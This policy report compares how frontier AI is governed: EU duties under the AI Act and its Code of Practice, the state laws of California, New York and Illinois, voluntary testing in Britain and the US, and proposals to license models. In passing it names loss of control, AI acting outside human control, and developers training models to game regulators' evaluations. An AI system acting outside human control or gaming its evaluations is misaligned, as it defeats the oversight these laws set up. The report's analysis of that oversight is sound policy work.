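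Independent reviewers may be hard to find, because many of the people who understand how frontier models behave in training work for the companies that train them, have worked for them, or want to. Even experts can be unsure what the evidence shows. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about how to put it together. If one side wrote up the most alarming interpretation and the other the most comforting, an official without much technical knowledge might believe whichever was better written, which would usually favor a developer with a large staff.

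Risk cases also have a drawback, because a reviewer can write a frightening one about almost any powerful technology, including those worth having. If every model came with a risk case predicting disaster, officials would learn to discount them, much as doctors stop noticing warnings when a drug label has too many. To remedy this, the reviewer could add a separate page giving her honest estimate of the risk and identifying which of her own arguments she finds convincing. The developer would have to answer those arguments in writing before the regulator decided.

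One chemist and one person who is good at breaking chatbots might need a couple of weeks to write a risk case for Marlow's tutor. They would need access to the tutor, the records of all nine nerve agent tests and a promise that Marlow couldn't edit what they wrote.

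## Frontier AI laws in force

METR could study Anthropic's internal data only because Anthropic gave it access. Officials in the European Union can now demand that kind of access. The EU and California already require the largest AI developers to write safety documents, and laws in New York and Illinois will start to apply in January 2027. But a developer does not need a regulator's permission to release a frontier model in any of these places.

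### Filing without approval

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* looks the most like a license. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model.

The statement must mainly identify the company, its offices, its biggest owners and three people whom officials can contact. Officials may ask for more information, but the law doesn't let them reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement is a registration, as is the nearly identical one that Illinois will require from January. California requires no such filing.

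In the EU, developers must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Those that follow the EU's Code of Practice also send in a safety framework and a report on each model. The report is due by the day the model goes on the market, but if the Commission's AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. Officials might therefore not read the full argument until three weeks after release, so a model can be on the market before they have accepted the argument for its safety.

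The EU can order a model off the market, but the model stays on sale while officials decide whether to do so. Under China's registration scheme, it would stay offline while officials decide.

### The EU's framework and model report

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these as risks of large-scale harm, such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

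The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act's duties. The Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

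A company that signs that chapter writes a framework covering all its models. For each main systemic risk, it defines measurable tiers of dangerous ability and describes the safeguards a model would need at each. It must also justify its claim that these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

The company then writes a Model Report before releasing a model. The report describes the model's versions and expected uses, explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, and includes all the test results relevant to those risks. It therefore has the scope, objectives, arguments and evidence of a safety case, though the Code doesn't call it one.

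Some of the required content would make it harder for a firm to mislead readers. A developer couldn't report only its best test results, as Marlow might have done. It must also provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. If one of them occurs after release, the developer must update the report and can't easily claim that the event doesn't matter.

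New tools, a serious incident or better test methods can also require an update. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new report before releasing the change. It must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The developer decides whether a change is material, as companies do in older industries, but unlike a British oil company, it doesn't have to wait for anyone to accept the revision.

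At least once a year, signatories also have to check their frameworks for what the Code calls "adherence" and "adequacy". Adherence means that the company did what it promised, and adequacy means that its promises were good enough for the risks. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test in English whether its model will explain how to make a nerve agent, and it runs that test. The company has followed its framework, but the framework is inadequate if the model gives out the recipe in French.

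Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of complying with the AI Act, so a developer could follow its own safety framework fully and still break the law.

But the developer makes all these judgments first, including where to set the tiers, so it matters that the Code brings in outsiders. A developer that uses no independent evaluators before release has to explain which exemption applies. Any evaluators it uses keep control over publishing their findings, which gives them better terms than METR had for its review of Anthropic's August report.

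After release, the developer must normally give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can seldom delay publication by more than 30 business days.

### What the AI Office can demand

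Nobody could enforce the EU's duties for the first year, until the AI Office's powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that this summer's amendments to the Act delayed other rules but not that date. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The extra year matters little for frontier AI, because developers will have replaced most of those models by then.

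Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model, or have independent experts test it, if that information isn't enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a European Commission regulation from July, allows officials to demand the model's weights, the servers it runs on and every level of access that employees have. Officials can also make the developer turn off any logging of what they do. This is useful because a company that could see the officials' questions could train its next model to answer them.

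When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. These would presumably include METR's agreements with the companies it reviews. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude people with such contracts, which is sensible because many of the best-qualified reviewers have them.

Once officials have found a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that the developer fix it. This report classes such a request as a direction, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

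It is less clear whether the Commission can order a developer to rewrite its safety argument. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission require measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, and Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation. So the Commission can order a developer to correct its description of a test. But the Code bases the Model Report on Article 55, which Article 93 doesn't mention. If a report describes the tests accurately but draws a weak conclusion from them, no provision clearly lets the Commission order a revision.

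Officials have ways around this. They can demand the missing analysis through an information request, and fine the developer if its answer is incomplete or misleading. If their own evaluation of the model raises a "serious and substantiated concern", they can require new safeguards, which the developer would then have to describe in a revised report. They can also fine the developer for failing to assess the risk properly. A determined official could probably get the chapter rewritten, but the offshore regulator can name the subjects it wants revised and set a deadline.

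The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets it keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is a risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a breach of the Act. This is the closest the EU comes to a veto before release. But officials would have to know enough about an unreleased model to suspect a breach, and they may not have received the Model Report yet.

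In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls the AI Office's technical dialogues with developers a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. If a developer offers new safeguards during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make those commitments binding. That makes negotiation more useful than it was for the FDA, which had no such power when it bargained with Merck over Vioxx. But the Act sets no deadline for ending a dialogue, so a developer could prolong one while customers use the model.

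A fine takes even longer because the Commission must first give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine afterward.

### California's published promises

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Like New York's, it puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns "catastrophic" risks, which Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues (2026) summarize as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

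California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its cybersecurity and its use of outside assessors, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The developer picks its own thresholds, and the section doesn't require them to be sensible.

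California requires developers to follow their own frameworks but does not require those frameworks to be adequate. This is still an improvement on voluntary frameworks, which companies could ignore. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to comply with its own framework.

Unfortunately, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. If it promises to stop training any model that scores above 50% on a hacking test, it must stop at 51% or break its promise, whereas a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is hard to break. Publication reduces this problem somewhat, because researchers and journalists can compare frameworks and point out the vague ones. How much developers care about such criticism probably depends on who else reads the frameworks.

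A developer can also change its commitments. If the company that scored 51% raises its limit to 70%, it has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but no official decides whether the justification is adequate. An American nuclear operator needs advance approval for much smaller changes.

When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The report must include the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the developer doesn't have to involve any. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. These summaries can cover models that the EU's Model Reports don't, because a developer doesn't have to submit a Model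 Report for a model it never puts on the market. But a summary gives the office little to check, and the law doesn't let the office send it back.

The attorney general might be able to force a few revisions. A framework that left out cybersecurity wouldn't comply with the law, and the company would presumably add a section to avoid a penalty. A poor section on cybersecurity would be much harder to challenge unless it was false. The law prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are made reasonably and in good faith.

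The penalties are also small. Even a company just over the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. According to Wilson Sonsini's comparison of the state laws, only the attorney general can seek these penalties, so a member of the public who spots a broken promise has to persuade that office to act.

In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature describes the aim as more transparency and acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The law gives outsiders more to read, and a few may notice a problem that the developer missed.

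### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York nearly went further. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could have broken that rule by releasing a dangerous model, however good its paperwork was.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments replaced the whole text with one modeled on California's law and dropped the ban on unreasonable risk.

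Hochul had a point, because a developer can't easily predict which risks a court will find unreasonable. But regulators often work with such standards. California's DMV applies the same one to driverless cars and lists topics to make the job more definite, whereas New York kept the list of topics but dropped the standard.

The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers the same ten topics as California's, but developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each one. This gives the attorney general a somewhat better argument against a vague framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

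New York will also have a dedicated office, within its Department of Financial Services, that large developers pay for. The office can make rules to carry out the law and can add reporting requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks. It might use these powers to specify how much detail is enough. Requiring a safer threshold would be harder, because the law leaves thresholds to the developer.

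Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. Advocates also wanted audits in California and New York, but lawmakers dropped them from both bills, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In Illinois, the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028, which leaves some time to train auditors.

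The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has several good protections for the audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts on frontier model safety. It gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

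The developer still chooses the auditor each year and could replace a strict one. It has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and it also sends the redacted copy to the state. The audit provisions give officials no right to an unredacted copy. Lawmakers may have expected officials to see unredacted copies, though, because another passage exempts those held by the state from public-records requests.

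More importantly, the auditor checks "compliance", meaning whether the developer followed its own framework. If the developer had committed to running the nerve agent test only in English, the auditor would confirm that it ran the test, and perhaps that a suitably senior person had signed it off. The auditor could recommend ways to comply more reliably, but the law doesn't require it to assess whether testing in English was enough. Haddon-Cave complained about audits of this sort.

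A good auditor may go further anyway. The report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the people in charge have real authority. A finding that they don't would embarrass a company that had just told investors it takes safety seriously. Illinois can also penalize a developer for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, on the same scale as New York, but it can't order the developer to write a better framework.

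The federal government may still override these state laws. A December 2025 executive order made that a goal, but Orzechowski and colleagues note that the order doesn't override them itself.

### Testing by invitation

Britain has no law of this kind. Under voluntary agreements, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let AISI test their models before release. AISI can tell a company what it found, but it can't require a fix or delay the release.

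Britain's voluntary testing works fairly well, at least while companies cooperate. AISI's testers see a model before the public does, which the EU's Model Report doesn't guarantee, and developers have good reason to want to learn of a dangerous flaw while it is easier to fix. But developers decide whether to submit their models. Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, which a legal commentary on Mondaq calls a first for a major model, and Britain had no legal power to require it.

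AISI's staff also know that a company they criticize can refuse them access to its next model. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government would consider legislation if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. That threat may be one of the better reasons for companies to keep cooperating.

The US federal government also relies on voluntary testing, under arrangements that followed an executive order in June 2026. The lawyer Jonathan Tam describes a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations alongside other industry-led safeguards, and notes that Congress has not passed any of the bills that would make these measures mandatory. As in Britain, officials can test a model and comment on it, but a developer that disagrees can release it unchanged.

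In all four laws, the developer writes the safety document. The table compares the other powers, with the voluntary tests for contrast.

| Arrangement | Required content | Outside review | Can officials order a rewrite? | If the developer refuses or breaks the rules | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Framework, plus a justified report on each model | Usually outside evaluators, and the AI Office can test the model | Technical documentation, yes; the safety argument, only indirectly | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or removal from the market | Follow it and make it adequate |
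| California | Framework on ten topics, plus a report at release | None required | No | Up to $1 million per violation | Follow it |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same topics "in detail", plus a report at release | None required | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Follow it |
| Illinois, framework and audit from January 2028 | Same topics as California, plus a report at release | Yearly audit of compliance | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Follow it |
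| British and US federal testing | None | Government testers, if the developer agrees | No | No penalty | None |

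## Proposed licensing of frontier AI

Developers can release a frontier model in Europe or the United States without a regulator's permission. Several proposals would change this, but some would only let the government stop a model it objects to. Under those, a developer might revise its safety document to keep its model from being stopped, but the government couldn't order a revision while the model stayed in use.

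Several public figures supported licensing AI in 2023. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, told a Senate committee that "we need a licensing regime", and Sam Altman told another committee that OpenAI supported licensing requirements like those in other safety-critical industries. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licenses for developers that managed their risks, tested models before release and reported harmful incidents. These brief statements of principle did not specify who would write the safety argument or who could send it back for revision.

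### A certificate for each model

*Certified Safe* (Cole Salvador, 2024) proposes a detailed licensing scheme, based mostly on how the FAA certifies a new type of aircraft and run by a new Federal AI Administration. A model would pass through five phases, and the agency would have to approve a document or an action in each before the developer could move on to the next.

In the first phase, Ideation, the developer talks informally with the agency and reports how much computing power it plans to use. A model that will take more than 10²⁶ operations to train needs a certificate. The agency can also require one for a somewhat smaller model if its design is unusual.

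The second phase, Before Training, ends with permission to train. In its application, the developer describes the model, its data, the timetable, safety measures, and security. The developer also predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts examines these predictions closely, because they determine how strong the safeguards have to be. If the agency can't verify the reasoning behind the predictions, it will probably refuse permission.

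During the third phase, Training, the developer tests saved copies of the model and compares the results with its forecast. If the results fall outside the expected range, the developer must revise the forecast, and the board can pause the run if it wouldn't have approved the revised forecast. OpenAI's rule for writing safety cases also depends on a forecast, but under Salvador's scheme the developer could lose weeks of training time if its forecast is bad.

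The agency and the developer write two more documents while the model trains. The agency leads the writing of the certification basis, which lists every requirement the model must meet. The developer leads the writing of the certification plan, which sets out the tests that will show the model meets them. The agency might require Marlow's tutor to refuse nerve agent questions however students phrase them. Marlow would propose the tests, and the agency could reject a plan with tests only in English.

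Aircraft requirements can be precise. One American rule requires emergency lights to have enough power to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. When standard rules don't cover an unusual design, the FAA adds special conditions. The Airbus A380 had 32 of them.

In the fourth phase, Compliance Showing and Finding, the developer runs the tests and submits a small safety case, which is a structured argument, for any requirement that a single test can't settle. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without saying in advance which ones. If the agency can't confirm that the model meets a requirement, it can ask for more experiments or a better argument. If it decides that the model doesn't meet the requirement, the developer can change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release the model in a more limited way.

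The agency itself then writes a deployment card stating where and how the developer may use the model, and any other use is illegal. The card records the agency's own decision, so it makes sense for the agency to write it, as it does for officials to write European plans for failing banks.

In the last phase, Post-Deployment, the agency inspects the developer and both sides keep testing the model. A developer that finds a new threat can keep the model on the market while training it to resist the threat, but must notify the agency. Drug companies can similarly strengthen a warning.

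Salvador's proposal gives the regulator the most control over what the developer writes, of those discussed here. The regulator sets the required content for each model, and can hold the model at every stage until the developer supplies a better document. But the scheme depends heavily on the certification basis, the list of requirements the model must meet. By agreeing to this list, the regulator accepts that a model meeting every requirement is ready for release, and Salvador admits that a complete list is hard to write. He suggests that early versions might rely more on broad principles, which would leave more of the argument to the developer.

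He is also a little too impressed by the FAA. His figure of just two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010 leaves out the two crashes abroad of the 737 MAX, a plane the FAA had certified.

### A year at Unicorn AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, published a different plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. It would cover developers that use at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would write a safety framework for five kinds of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons; hacking; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and AI that acts outside human control. For each risk, it would explain how it tests its models, why those tests are good enough, which results would make it act, and when it would tell the government.

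The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks and regularly update those standards, but could never accept a lower margin of safety than before. It would check whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework met the standards. Illinois will require only a check that developers follow their frameworks. ARI would eventually let private reviewers help with that check, but only the government would ever judge whether a framework met the standards.

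ARI's *The Frontier Scenario* illustrates the plan with a year in the life of an invented company, Unicorn AI. The time limits in Unicorn's case come from this story, and the blueprint doesn't specify them.

Unicorn files its framework within 60 days of becoming large enough for the law to cover it. The regulator reviews and approves the framework before publishing it. This is the first point at which the regulator can force a rewrite, because the law requires the framework to meet minimum standards.

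A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners then works permanently at Unicorn, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. They see its internal test results and the records of who raised which concerns, but they don't approve its research or sit in on product decisions. Because they learn how the company normally works, the lead examiner would notice changes that an annual auditor could easily miss, such as a test that used to take six weeks suddenly taking two.

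Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before it starts using a new model internally. A separate team of government specialists has 30 days to test a version without the usual safeguards, and must give a written reason for any extension. If the team finds no problem, Unicorn may proceed without explicit approval, even if the team missed a problem because it was short of staff.

In the story, the specialists find that the model is better at hacking than Unicorn's own tests had suggested, and that it crosses a threshold in the company's framework. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to reply with a plan. The company offers better tests, a repeat of its own evaluation and more safeguards, and keeps the model out of internal use in the meantime.

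The letter holds Unicorn to a threshold and a response that the company wrote itself, and doesn't require it to rewrite its framework. If Unicorn had set a higher threshold, the same result might not have stopped anything, unless the government's minimum standards were stricter.

A few months later, the regulator learns from the dispute and adds a minimum method for testing hacking ability. Every covered developer then has 60 days to revise its framework and resubmit it. This is slower than a direction to one company, but it fixes the same weakness across the industry. The story doesn't cover what happens if the regulator rejects the new version.

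The blueprint partly addresses this by calling for further development or deployment to halt until the two sides settle any disagreement about whether a safeguard is adequate. This could matter more than the seven-day deadline because delay would hurt the developer. By contrast, Merck could keep selling Vioxx during 14 months of talks about its label.

Banking shows why examiners need this kind of backing. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. They were close enough to the bank to see much of what was wrong, but the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they hadn't done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

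The blueprint would let senior officials respond to dangers that the standards don't anticipate by ordering a developer to stop work, add safeguards or recall a model. Their order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

ARI also describes how private review could work if enough good reviewers ever exist. The developer would choose one reviewer for each risk and the government would assign another. Fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs, and no reviewer could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. A developer could still drop a strict reviewer it had chosen, but not the one the government had assigned. Illinois's audit law has no such protection.

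### Stopping a model without rewriting its document

Anthropic published a legislative proposal in June 2026. Dario Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that outsiders would have to test the largest models for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks. Under the draft bill, registered evaluators would do the testing, but only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

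Amodei compares his proposal to the FAA, but the FAA must certify a new type of aircraft before it can carry passengers. Under his proposal, the government would have to go to court and win. Involving a judge would help protect against the political favoritism that Amodei also worries about. But his outline doesn't include a power to send back a developer's safety document. A developer might offer to revise the document to avoid a court case, but could leave it unchanged if it expected to win.

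The House's FRONTIER Act is even further from licensing models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with others on July 23, 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, reports on models, independent audits and incident reporting, and a developer's duties would depend on its size.

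Under the bill, the government would instead license the reviewers, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this approach. These would be competing verification organizations, and the government could revoke a reviewer's license if its work proved poor in practice. Developers and reviewers would both have to meet a standard of "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", which is stricter than the duty the state laws impose.

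Fathom supports the bill but also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Under the bill, a reviewer might find a large gap in a developer's framework, and officials would have little power to get it fixed until it was almost too late.

The bill may change a good deal before Congress votes on it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. By November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws and was considering going ahead without Obernolte. Democrats take control of both houses in January.

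On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for more than Anthropic had proposed in June. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally, or releasing it. Officials could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable, or if the developer's safety and security didn't match the model's abilities. Independent evaluators would work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee.

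Amodei would also make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, which would give people time to study the new model. The regulator could extend the wait. METR's examination of automated research at Anthropic took about 11 weeks, so a 90-day wait would allow time for one such review, but not much time to rewrite the safety case afterward.

The plan would give officials leverage over the risk assessment at three points, but it leaves unclear whether they would have the most important power, which is to block a model because its assessment is poor. With that power, they could probably get the assessment rewritten. If they instead had to prove that the model itself was dangerous, a poor assessment would make their job harder. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks who would decide what these assessments must contain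 and whether they are good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than licensing, with a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). No safety case would be good enough for a system covered by that ban.

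| Proposal | Who sets the required content | Can officials compel a revision? | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador's scheme | The regulator, separately for each model | Yes, by refusing to let the model into the next phase | The regulator |
| ARI's blueprint | The regulator, through minimum standards for frameworks | Yes, when it sets new standards or finds a framework inadequate | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
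| Anthropic's draft bill | The law names four risks to test | Not directly | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The law sets a general standard, and licensed reviewers develop methods | Apparently not at an early stage | The government, once a catastrophe is imminent |
| Amodei's November plan | The law requires risk assessments, but their contents are undecided | Only by threatening to block the model | The regulator |

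### The case for approval before release

The main argument for approval before release is that a regulator has the most leverage while a company is still waiting to sell. Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West drew this lesson from the FDA in a 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, writing that control over market entry gives the agency "a big stick". The FDA's long negotiation over the Vioxx label supports their argument.

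American drug law also shows what can happen without such a check. In 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavor, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In 1938, Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, though the FDA had only 60 days to object.

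Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used that power in 1960 and 1961, when she repeatedly asked the company that wanted to sell thalidomide for better evidence. Her requests kept the drug off the American market until doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects, which she hadn't known about when she first objected.

The comparison with AI is only partly encouraging. Kelsey could learn from what happened in countries that had already allowed thalidomide. If every country held back a new AI model, regulators would have only tests and limited trials to rely on. Harm from releasing it in one country first might spread to others.

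Approval also gives developers a reason to spend money on finding ways to show that a model resists theft or refuses dangerous requests, because they can't sell it until they do. Salvador argues that a regulator with the power to recall a model already controls its release in practice. That seems too strong, because officials have to discover a problem before they can recall a model, while approval requires the developer to make its case before anyone uses it.

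ARI adds that the United States already has informal licensing. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. In its blueprint, published that August, ARI complained that the administration was still regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. A developer can't revise its safety document to meet criteria it doesn't know. This is a good argument for written rules, although an opponent of licensing could reply that the government should stop interfering.

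A badly designed approval system could also delay releases without making them much safer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that such a requirement would only be as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up, so it would achieve little without funding for enough evaluators.

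### Too much power, or power for the wrong people

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, objects to licensing because of its scope and the power it would concentrate. People use a frontier model for almost everything, so an agency that licenses the model gets some influence over medicine, education, journalism and much else. It might start with biological weapons and later come under pressure to consider lost jobs or political bias. The politicians in charge of it could also favor a friendly company, or punish one that had refused a government contract.

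Supporters of licensing mostly reply that the law can limit the agency. Anthropic's proposal covers only four risks and relies on a judge. ARI's proposal covers a handful of companies, requires emergency orders to go to court within days, and expires after nine years unless Congress renews it.

These limits would help, but ARI's plan doesn't fully answer Ball. The regulator could add new kinds of risk but couldn't drop the original five on its own, so its scope would be more likely to grow than shrink. Unicorn's dispute with the government also never becomes public, which protects the company's secrets but prevents outsiders from telling whether the regulator treated a rival more gently. Publishing a redacted version of each findings letter after the dispute ended would make favoritism easier to spot.

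Ball would rather have government-authorized private bodies set standards for developers that choose to join them. Competition among them might produce better methods than a single agency would, and no official would control the whole field. The FRONTIER Act's licensed reviewers might offer some of the same benefits.

ARI replies that a healthy market in such reviewers doesn't yet exist, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with only about five frontier labs, a government team could be faster and more independent. Competition also works best when customers can learn from reviewers' failures, but with catastrophic risks, the first clear proof that a reviewer was careless might be a catastrophe.

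There's also some doubt about whether licensing would work. *AI Regulation*, by Ho and co-authors, examines it alongside disclosure, registration and auditing, and warns that lawyers sometimes propose rules that are technically impossible. Salvador himself raises the similar problem that a requirement is useless if no reliable test can show whether a model meets it. But without such a test, developers would also struggle to argue that their models are safe, and releasing the models without a license wouldn't make them less dangerous.

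Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The Blaze's opinion piece *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) makes a similar argument about Amodei's earlier call to slow down. Large companies can absorb the cost of complying more easily than new competitors and have more influence over common standards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would hurt it less than it would hurt a startup.

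The usual reply is that startups would be exempt. ARI's thresholds exclude any company that spends less than $100 million a year on training, and Salvador's exclude models that need less computing power than the largest ones. These thresholds protect small firms, but a company would have to start complying just as it was about to catch up with the leaders. Salvador accepts that the process might be too burdensome for new entrants, and that some might need subsidies.

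Anthropic's interest doesn't show that its proposal is wrong. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for careless harm even if they followed the federal rules. A company looking only for protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably have asked for the opposite of both.

The risk of capture is greater in the detailed standards. ARI wants the regulator to use its own judgment, but also to draw on developers' published commitments and research. The largest developers publish the most and employ the most specialists, so their methods could easily become the minimum for everyone. That would be fine if those methods were the safest available, but they might only be the ones that suit companies with thousands of engineers. A newcomer with a cheaper and equally good test would then need a way to get it accepted. Salvador's scheme allows this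 by having the developer propose its own tests and the regulator decide whether they're good enough.
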